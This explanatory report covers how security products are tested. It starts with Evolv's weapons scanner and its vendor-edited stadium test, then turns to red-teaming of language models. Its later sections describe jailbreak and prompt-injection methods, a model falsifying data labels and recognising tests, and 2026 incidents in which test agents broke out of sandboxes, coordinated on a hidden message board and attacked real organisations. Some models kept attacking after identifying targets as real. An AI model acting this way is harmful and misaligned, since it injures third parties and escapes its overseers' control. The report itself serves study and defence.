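People walk past the pillars of Evolv's scanner at an entrance without stopping or emptying their pockets. Ferguson (2024), a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the system uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. Software then flags the objects that look like weapons. *Scanner Sees Guns, Misses Knives* reports that Evolv trained the software on roughly 50,000 scans and that the system can screen 3,600 people an hour, supposedly ten times as many as a walk-through metal detector.

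If the software finds a likely weapon, it alerts the guards, who check the person. Customers can adjust the sensitivity. As with the threshold in face recognition, a setting that finds more weapons also leads guards to stop more people who aren't carrying one.

Evolv said its AI could tell a gun from a phone or a bunch of keys, which an ordinary metal detector cannot do. In 2021 its chief executive, Peter George, said the company had signatures for "all the weapons that are out there", including all guns, all bombs and all large tactical knives. Evolv also promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website.

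In the complaint that EFF quotes, the FTC called the difference between the Express and metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction", because the Express detects only metal objects and harmless ones can set it off. This undersells the software a little, since if it works, sorting metal objects by shape leaves guards with fewer bags to open. But the scanner still cannot detect weapons that contain no metal.

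### The stadium test

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, advises stadiums on security. It runs "operational exercises", in which invited experts watch a product at a real event and score it from 0 to 3 against a list of criteria. It held one for the Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021.

NCS4 published a 25-page report in March 2022 with an overall score of 2.84. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that Evolv withheld a 52-page version. In that version, Evolv's Express scanner detected many types of gun every time, but it missed micro-compact handguns on two passes and detected knives only 58% of the time.

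The BBC reported 24 knife tests, so 58% means 14 detections and 10 misses. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 37% to 78%, but it easily rules out a scanner that finds nearly all knives. The 58% also depends on which knives the testers chose, because the scanner never detected some of them. A visitor carrying one of those knives would have had much better than a 42% chance of getting through. The testers used one of the scanner's highest sensitivity settings, so a venue with a lower setting should expect more misses.

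IPVM gives a 92% detection rate for the small pistols, which fits 22 detections in 24 passes. One evaluator noted that the rate had been 100% before "adding additional rigors". The evaluator didn't explain the phrase, but it suggests that both misses came after the testers made the task harder. If half of the passes were harder, the detection rate for those was 10 in 12, or 83%. Someone smuggling in a gun would also try to make detection hard, so the lower figure would be more relevant to a stadium.

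Averaging hid these results in the public report. Knives scored 1.3 out of 3 in one of eight assessments of metal weapons, but the public report gave only the average of the eight, 2.7. If the eight had equal weight, the other seven averaged 2.9.

The problem was even harder to see in the overall score, which gave knife detection the same weight as a tablet icon that warns of a lost connection. With $n$ equally weighted criteria, losing $d$ points on one lowers the average by only $d/n$. With a hypothetical 40 criteria, a scanner that failed completely on knives would lose less than 0.08 points overall.

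The criterion for knives set no minimum detection rate, although NCS4's criteria for detecting objects usually set one. The testers also did not try laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects, so the test left out the false alarms that matter most to schools, where many students carry a laptop.

### Payment, criteria and editing

IPVM obtained more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts through a public records request. NBC Chicago reports that IPVM received the 52-page report by mistake, and that the university later refused to give NBC a copy. IPVM shared the documents with the BBC, and both published their findings in 2022. Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union defended IPVM against legal threats over its reporting.

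IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft agreement that names Evolv as "sponsor" of the exercise at a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs estimated at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. Daniel Ward, the NCS4 director in charge of the exercise, had invited Evolv to sponsor a conference in May 2021, and the two sides were still discussing sponsorship three weeks before the report came out. The public report mentioned none of this.

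NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the criteria in July 2021. Evolv wrote the first draft and delivered the final version the day before the test. In August, Ward told the company that its list of criteria was rather short and that this was "a great time to showcase" whatever it usually showed in demonstrations. A tester should be looking for what the product does badly, and Ward's advice was better suited to a sales presentation.

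NCS4 sent Evolv a draft of the report in December. Richard Abraham, the Evolv vice-president who managed the exercise for the company, replied that the results "appear lower than expected". In January Evolv listed several scores it considered a bit low. In a version dated 19 January, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. Another edit changed "will" to "may" in a warning about umbrellas and similar objects causing false alerts.

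After at least 14 drafts, there were two reports, a public one and a longer one that Evolv controlled access to. The public version also left out the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers" about the knife results.

The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief, Dana Loof, asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it. Another score, a 2.0 for a tool that lets users explore sensitivity settings, became "N/A". NCS4 said the evaluators had not observed that function adequately, though its original draft had listed ratings from all three.

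On the day of publication, Abraham wrote on Evolv's website that the results came from a "trusted, fully independent third party".

### The replies, and IPVM's own interests

Evolv did not dispute the withheld results. Loof said that the company had only commented on the drafts and had never asked for changes to the scores, and that individual evaluators had approved any changes to their feedback. Her own request to delete the audible alarm score seems to contradict her claim about the scores.

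She also argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint. A list of knives that get through would indeed help someone planning an attack, but NCS4 could have published the overall miss rate without naming the knives, as the BBC did. Customers and prospective buyers could read the full report only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. NCS4 told IPVM that Evolv had demanded this, according to IPVM's *Smart Metal / "Weapon" Detectors Tutorial*. Parents therefore could not learn about the knives, and a school could do so only if it knew to ask.

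NCS4's executive director, Stacey Hall, said Evolv had made no direct edits, because NCS4 kept the original document and used tracked changes only to collect feedback. She added that the exercise lacked the controls needed for validation, and that its reports were "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Her account answers some of the criticism of NCS4 but contradicts Evolv, which had advertised the report as third-party validation.

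IPVM sells subscriptions to its research, as notices in its *Evolv Raises Guidance Q3 2022* show, and a scandal probably attracts subscribers. Its articles use strong language, accuse an Evolv executive of lying and contain some slips. One dates the stadium test to 2022, and IPVM gives the knife detection rate as 53%, while the BBC and NBC Chicago give 58%. These problems would matter more if readers had to take IPVM's word for everything, as they largely had to with Kneron's mask tests. But the BBC also saw the report and the emails, and Evolv and NCS4 disputed what the edits meant, not whether the documents were genuine.

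### The stabbing in Utica

In March 2022, the month NCS4 published its report, the school board in Utica, New York, bought $3.7 million of Evolv scanners for 13 schools. On 31 October a student at Proctor High School stabbed another student several times. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* cites a source at the school who had seen the security footage and said the attacker had walked through the scanners. The BBC says the knife was more than nine inches long, while the FTC says it was seven. At either length, it was the kind of large knife George had said his company's system recognised.

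Brian Nolan, the district's superintendent, said its investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". The BBC asked Evolv whether it had told schools about the knife test results. Evolv did not answer, but pointed to a blog post in which George wrote that the company explained all limitations to its customers.

The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but kept the scanners in the other 12 schools because it couldn't afford to remove them. Staff in those schools later found three more knives, all because somebody had reported them. The students with the knives said they had walked straight through the scanners.

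The FTC adds in its complaint that officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing and got a false alarm rate of 50%. If this means that half of the students without weapons set off the alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 students every morning, and the scanner would lose most of its advantage over a metal detector.

In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives, but said that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. The company also advised schools to install conveyor belts so that laptops and other harmless items could bypass the scanner. Its competitors face a similar trade-off. KETR's *Commerce ISD rolls out weapons detection as part of $500,000 security overhaul* (2026) reports that students in a district that bought scanners from CEIA may have to pass laptops and some binders around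 the machine.

### The FTC's complaint and settlement

On 26 November 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against Evolv and a proposed settlement, which its commissioners had approved 5-0. In the first count, the FTC accused the company of deceptively claiming that the Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In the second, it alleged that Evolv had advertised the NCS4 test as independent without disclosing that the company had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report and sponsored luncheons.

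No court has ruled on these allegations. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and Evolv settled without admitting or denying the claims. Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, said the inquiry was about "past marketing language", according to BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*. The knife results and the editing are better established than the legal charge of deception, because they are based on NCS4's own records.

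A federal magistrate judge in Massachusetts approved the order on 5 December. Under the text attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may still make claims about detection, false alarms or test results if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. If the evidence is a test, qualified people must have conducted and evaluated it objectively, using methods their profession accepts. EFF read the order more strictly, as a ban on any claim about weapons detection, and asked what Evolv had left to sell. The order does not require Evolv to commission a new test or publish the old one.

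Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. This excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or added units more than 45 days after they began using the scanners. Utica also appears not to have qualified, since its board bought the scanners in March 2022. Schools that cancelled owed nothing further but got no refund. FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that the agency was rewriting contracts, and Ferguson thought it was at the very edge of its authority.

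Investors sued Evolv in March 2024, alleging that false claims about its scanners had led to federal investigations and a fall in the share price (Law360, 2024). That year the company also changed its claims about testing by the British government to "better reflect the process taken", according to Counter-IED Report's *AI weapons scanner Evolv backtracks on UK testing claims*.

Evolv kept growing despite all this. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In November, finanzen.at's *Evolv Technologies A stellte Ergebnisse des abgelaufenen Quartals vor* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $47.3 million, about 10% more than a year earlier.

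### What the New York subway trial measured

Between July and October 2024, New York City tried Evolv's scanners in 20 subway stations. EFF gives the results as 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. If each scan was of one person and every knife set off an alarm, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 12 | Unknown |
| No weapon | 118 | Unknown |
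| Total | 130 | 2,619 |

About 4% of the scans produced a false alarm, far below the 50% alleged at the school. The subway scanners may have had a lower setting, and their passengers fewer laptops. The share of alarms that found a weapon was

$$\frac{12}{12+118} \approx 9\%.$$

An officer responding to an alarm would therefore have found no weapon about ten times out of eleven. EFF considers this dangerous in itself, because police who expect an armed person may hurt someone who is unarmed.

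The detection rate is a different fraction. If the scanners missed $m$ weapons, it is

$$\frac{12}{12+m}.$$

The trial does not show how many weapons the scanners missed ($m$). If they missed none, they detected every weapon. If they missed 9, the detection rate was 57%, close to the result for knives in Columbus, and if they missed 108, it was 10%. The figures that EFF reports would be the same in all three cases. The trial also does not show whether the scanners found no guns because no passenger carried one or because they missed some.

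To estimate $m$, the city would have had to search a sample of the people who set off no alarm, or send testers through with weapons, as government inspectors do covertly at airports. The Columbus evaluators knew what was going through the scanner, so their test, despite its faults, is better evidence about missed weapons than the city's trial, even though the trial had over a hundred times as many scans as their knife test.

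### What satisfied customers can see

NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports high satisfaction with the Express among schools and venues, including Disney and National Football League stadiums, and says the scanners have found weapons there. Rachel Greenstadt, an NYU professor, said "those gains are real" but that a big gap remained between the promises and the reality.

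The Columbus results support her on both points. A scanner that finds most guns while people keep walking is valuable to a stadium, where stopping everyone at a metal detector causes long queues. It is worth much less to a school worried about knives. A school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. According to district data obtained by NBC Chicago, the scanners found five knives but repeatedly raised alarms over laptops and other harmless items.

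Customer satisfaction, like the subway figures, is a poor measure of how many weapons the scanners miss. A head teacher sees the queue, the false alarms and the knives that staff take away, but learns of a missed knife only if a student reports it or uses it. Positive reviews are still good evidence that the scanners are convenient and sometimes find weapons.

### A third party that was not independent

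NCS4 was separate from Evolv, carried a university's name and used experts from outside the company, so its report would have satisfied a rule that required only a third-party test.

Evolv paid for the test, wrote the criteria and decided which results the public would see, while NCS4 was asking it for more sponsorship. The evaluators still found the problem with knives and recommended telling customers, so the test worked to that extent. Evolv's control over publication did the most damage, because it let the company keep that finding out of the public report and advertise the rest as independent. Payment alone did not make the test unreliable. Microsoft commissioned Blackwing's embarrassing test of fingerprint readers, and vendors pay for FIDO's certification tests but do not set the pass marks.

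A buyer or regulator could prevent this by having someone other than the vendor choose the test weapons and the required detection rates, and by publishing a separate detection rate for each kind of weapon. Rules for auditors address similar conflicts of interest. The vendor could still correct factual errors and ask the tester to withhold details that would help an attacker, but should not be able to remove a low score.

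## Red teaming language models before release

Developers of large language models invite outsiders to attack a new model before release, decide how much access to give them, and publish most of the results themselves. The results usually appear in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Evolv had a similar arrangement with NCS4, so it matters what the testers can see and whether they can publish on their own.

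Testers mostly look for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of such requests. A prompt injection targets an agent, which is a model that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

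### One model, from scope to retest

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The model's outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI; and two security companies, Irregular and Gray Swan.

Red teaming starts with choosing which harms to look for. OpenAI described three catastrophic ways Astra's hacking ability could be used: to create self-spreading malware for a widely used system, to disrupt critical infrastructure, and to break into international financial systems in an attack that costs billions. It also considered harmful actions that Astra might take without being asked. Each outside tester then worked on a narrower question.

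| Tester | Question | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Does Astra deceive or sabotage? | It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| UK AI Security Institute | Does Astra attack outsiders during a simulated hacking exercise? | It did in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly barred internet access |
| Irregular | What can Astra break into? | It solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware |
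| Gray Swan | Can hidden instructions hijack Astra? | An estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts |

What testers can learn depends on their access to the model. A tester with only the public interface works under the same conditions as an ordinary attacker. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Access to internals, such as the model's reasoning or the monitoring software, helps a tester work out why an attack succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends that testers attack safeguards on a model with a representative set in place. It suggests that a version with less safety training may help for measuring what the model can do.

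Gray Swan attacked a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Apollo had a near-final version for three days. On two of those days, it had high-volume access and could read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI doesn't say how many days the other three testers had for these tests. It gave the UK institute much deeper access from May to August 2025, when they worked together on an earlier model, GPT-5, and on ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reports that the institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with their guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and OpenAI's monitoring models.

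People write some attacks by hand, and programs generate many more. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK institute who made a dangerous request, got a refusal, and had a program send thousands of prompts until the model complied. Developers can search on a far larger scale. For GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running a single chip for about 80 years. Apollo's three days look short by comparison, although processor time cannot replace an expert's judgement.

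OpenAI attacked Astra with a fixed set of hostile prompts and also with attacking models that changed tactics during a conversation. In the second test, the attacker had $n$ attempts, and Astra passed only if it resisted all of them. The fixed set was easier for Astra because OpenAI had built it from prompts meant to defeat older models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for a version of its predecessor called GPT-5.6 Sol. The use of prompts aimed at older models may have widened that gap. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI took half of the fixed set from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not do well merely by having practised against that attacker.

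OpenAI's public account of the safeguards summarises an internal report. As with Evolv's scanner, the public cannot read the full version. The reason for withholding it is better here, because the report contains details that could help attackers, and anyone with an internet connection could try a published jailbreak. Readers still have to trust OpenAI's selection of what to publish.

The UK AI Security Institute can correct that selection because it publishes under its own name. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. In these attacks, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. OpenAI's summary of the test gives Astra's results without that comparison, and its overview calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's finding and OpenAI's claim may both be true,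 since OpenAI based its claim on other tests. But someone who read only the system card would not have learned that Astra did worse than earlier models on this one.

The developer then reproduces the jailbreak, changes the model or its filters, and tries the attack again. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Some repairs are quick. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

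Outside testers do not always retest a system after a fix. After the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying the final version. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the fault is gone, much as with the patches for the laptop sensors Blackwing tested.

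### No single correct answer

Testers often don't know whether a language model should have answered a question, whereas a laboratory testing a fingerprint reader always knows that it should admit only the owner. A nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question about a drug in the same words. Refusing both would fail the nurse, much as an overly strict fingerprint reader locks out a phone's owner, so OpenAI measures needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Graders must also decide whether a vague or partly wrong answer gave the attacker any real help, and reasonable people will disagree.

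How testers score refusals can decide a test's result. One of OpenAI's tests for Astra had 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with a warning threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI could not tell whether it could have answered them correctly. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%, and OpenAI cautiously used that figure.

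Developers now use other language models to grade most large tests, because nobody could read tens of thousands of conversations. If a share $p$ of answers is harmful, and the grader catches a share $s$ of those but also flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured failure rate is

$$r = ps + (1-p)f.$$

If 1% of answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the measured rate is 2.9%, and fewer than a third of the flagged answers are harmful. Rare failures are the hardest to measure this way. OpenAI used Astra to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor wrongly flagged one task in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false flags. The comparison between the models is more reliable than either count, as long as the monitor errs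 at the same rates on both.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people who red team generative AI and found that 11 of 15 had high hopes for automated tools but avoided relying on the existing ones. One said the tools could not judge some content accurately and people still had to review it.

Language models also change faster than phones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several new models, updates and addenda to system cards from the two months after Astra's release. On 29 September it also added an appendix to Astra's card for a product called dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Testing Astra as a chatbot would reveal little about an agent that works unattended for days. Phone makers update their software too, but the camera stays the same. A laboratory can buy the handset and repeat its test a year later, whereas a tester can repeat a test on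 an old version of a closed language model only if the developer keeps that version available.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards, which is easier to interpret than the share of prompts a model refuses. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A jailbroken model gave forbidden information nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

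Part of the 40-fold difference reflects what attackers already knew. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness. For the newer system, the institute had to invent an attack because the developer had blocked the known ones, which is real progress. The seven hours measure how long the first attacker needs, which is the right measure while the jailbreak stays secret. If somebody published it, the next attacker would again need only minutes until the developer fixed the weakness.

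Protection also varies within a single model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at the institute took about five hours to jailbreak requests about biological misuse, where developers have spent the most effort, and 10 minutes for other kinds of request. Sometimes a model answered a harmful request without any jailbreak. Models whose files anyone can download are weaker still, because a user can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the files back.

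The institute's latest published time for developing a jailbreak appears to be six hours, for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The earlier test, which took seven hours, concerned biology. Other kinds of misuse had been much easier to unlock, so six hours for hacking suggests that at least one developer has strengthened its safeguards in a neglected area. However, this is one attack on one model, and a luckier team might have needed one hour. In February the institute had also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may become a poorer guide to the effort an attack requires.

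A jailbreak on this scale shows that the safeguards of a particular version failed against skilled people with the access they had. A beginner might not be able to do the same, and the institute expects that one would take far longer. The jailbreak is also not evidence that the answers would work in a laboratory, because the institute's measure of compliance does not cover whether a novice could use them.

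The institute does not name the two systems in its comparison, and The New York Times, whose article The Star republished, agreed to withhold the name of the model its reporter saw fail. Withholding the names protects a model that still has the fault. It also means that companies choosing between chatbots get less information from a government laboratory than phone buyers get from Which? magazine.

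### Attacks designed for the defence

In 2025 Gray Swan and the UK institute held a public competition to attack AI agents, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants tried to make 22 agents break rules in 44 realistic settings, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. They submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

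That is a success rate of only about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying. When the organisers ran the best attacks against 19 models, nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The 3% also includes every beginner's failed experiment, so it is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would achieve. The competition's most useful finding may be that a model's capability is a weak predictor of how well it resists attack. In the institute's comparison, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), so buyers cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest.

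Gray Swan's test of Astra used attacks from two similar contests held earlier in 2026. The 1,810 selected attacks had an estimated success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a fair comparison of the two models on attacks that people had already found. But a real attacker would design attacks for Astra, and presumably nobody had done so in these contests, which ended months before its release.

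*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original tests, almost no attacks got past most of these defences, but those tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power. They defeated all 12, with success rates above 90% against most. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who got past every defence they faced.

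The paper weakens the evidence for any defence whose designers tested it only against old attacks. Talos's failed attempts on Windows laptops likewise did not show that other attacks would fail. The paper does not show that 90% of attacks on a commercial chatbot would succeed, because the 12 defences came from research papers and some of the attacks used a model's internal calculations, which a customer cannot see. A company may also combine several defences and ban accounts used for repeated attacks.

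*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from the work of Microsoft's red team. One is that simple methods, such as hand-written prompts, often work as well as sophisticated mathematics, which fits McAfee's experience with a strip of tape. Another is to test the whole product, not just the model. In one video-processing product, the team found an outdated software component that could let an attacker reach internal systems.

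The team also warns against treating red teaming as a benchmark, since red teamers look for harms that no benchmark yet tests for. Automation lets them run more tests, but people still have to judge some results, such as whether a chatbot responded well to someone in distress. The paper is Microsoft's account of its own work and gives no overall failure rate for the hundred products, so it is more useful as advice on method than as evidence that the products are safe. Its last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems never ends, and the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker.

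### When a model passes

In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo found that Astra did so in 0.17% of runs. When the prompt explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The calculation used for Talos's fake fingers rules out a rate above about 0.015% for that task.

Yet Apollo concluded that the low rates it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It had little time, and Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Unlike a phone or fingerprint reader, a model can recognise a test and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Running the same test more times would not fix that.

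The same doubt can also make a bad result look worse than it is. The UK institute designed its supply-chain exercise after models had attacked real software projects during evaluations. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it has correctly concluded that they are simulated, the 60 attacks in 499 runs are weaker evidence of danger. The institute was still investigating when OpenAI published the card. It noted that in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described part of a real environment as simulated before acting, so Astra's reasoning does little to reduce the concern.

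Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts ran longer tests, giving Astra the source code of well-protected software and up to 64 helper agents. Astra broke into a browser version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The targets may not have been equally difficult. Even so, someone who had read only Irregular's result might have concluded that Astra could not break into hardened software, when it could with a different set-up.

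On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that the most dangerous attacks might emerge only after release, when many more people try to attack the model. A test that finds no failures is still useful if the tester states which attacks were tried, for how long and with what access, because it shows that those attacks failed.

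### Pressure to let the defenders win

System cards describe testing at a few large companies that chose to publish. Ren and colleagues studied more ordinary workplaces by interviewing 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The interviewees included employees of technology companies, contractors, university researchers and a government adviser. More than half had less than a year of experience.

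Red teaming tended to start late. Eleven participants described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described testing that began just before release. A serious finding at that stage can delay the launch or force engineers to rebuild the product, so managers have a reason not to want one. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that they "needed to let the blue team win" (the defenders) to avoid trouble later.

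Another contractor's team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders had no way to repair the fault. Managers at first thought the team's fake disaster reports might make good publicity, but then ordered the attacks to stop. The testers were also outnumbered. One project set six junior red teamers against 17 senior engineers, and another left the red teaming to four part-time interns.

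Official requirements did not always help. A government adviser tested a chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which limited the search to harms already on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her firm aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety because it expected regulators to target the least compliant.

The sample is too small, and too dependent on participants recommending one another, to show how common any of this is in China, let alone elsewhere. It does show how a test can find no problems without anyone falsifying a result, if a manager ends it early or asks the testers to hold back. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper and findings threaten the launch less. Outsourcing would not be enough to remove the pressure, since both people who described being told to let the defenders win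 were outside contractors.

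## AI tests that reached real organisations in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents taking part in hacking tests attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Red teamers are supposed to work within agreed limits, and these organisations had not agreed to be tested. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The tester builds a simulated company network, hides secret information (the flag) in it and tells the agent to break in and retrieve the flag. The results help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The test harms nobody as long as the agent stays inside the simulated network.

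The 2026 cases include both out-of-scope behaviour and escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain an agent, and EDRM (2026) warns against confusing the two.

| Tester | Models | How agents got online | Real targets | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | They broke through the isolation | Hugging Face and other services | OpenAI investigated a security alert on 19 July |
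| Irregular | Anthropic | Access left on by mistake | Three organisations | Anthropic searched its records from 23 July |
| Irregular | OpenAI | Access left on by mistake | A website | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Irregular | Meta | Access left on by mistake | A company | Irregular says it told all relevant labs in late July |
| Irregular | Google | Access left on by mistake | Three companies | Irregular says it told all relevant labs in late July |
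| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access allowed on purpose | People and projects on GitHub | AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The intruders were AI agents running with reduced safeguards in an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them offline, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it contacted Hugging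 Face to have credentials revoked and found that they already had been.

The test's design contributed to this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

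Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several early signs. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp its importance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, which weakens the claim.

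Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour in August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack on Hugging Face but leave out the warnings in May and most of the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The analysis could therefore explain how the agents worked together, but could not easily explain why OpenAI's staff had not stopped them sooner. Advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said that OpenAI's own report did not settle which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

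### One tester and four developers

OpenAI announced its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. All six runs used environments from Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company noticed until the review.

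In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it identified the system as real but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model wrote early in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

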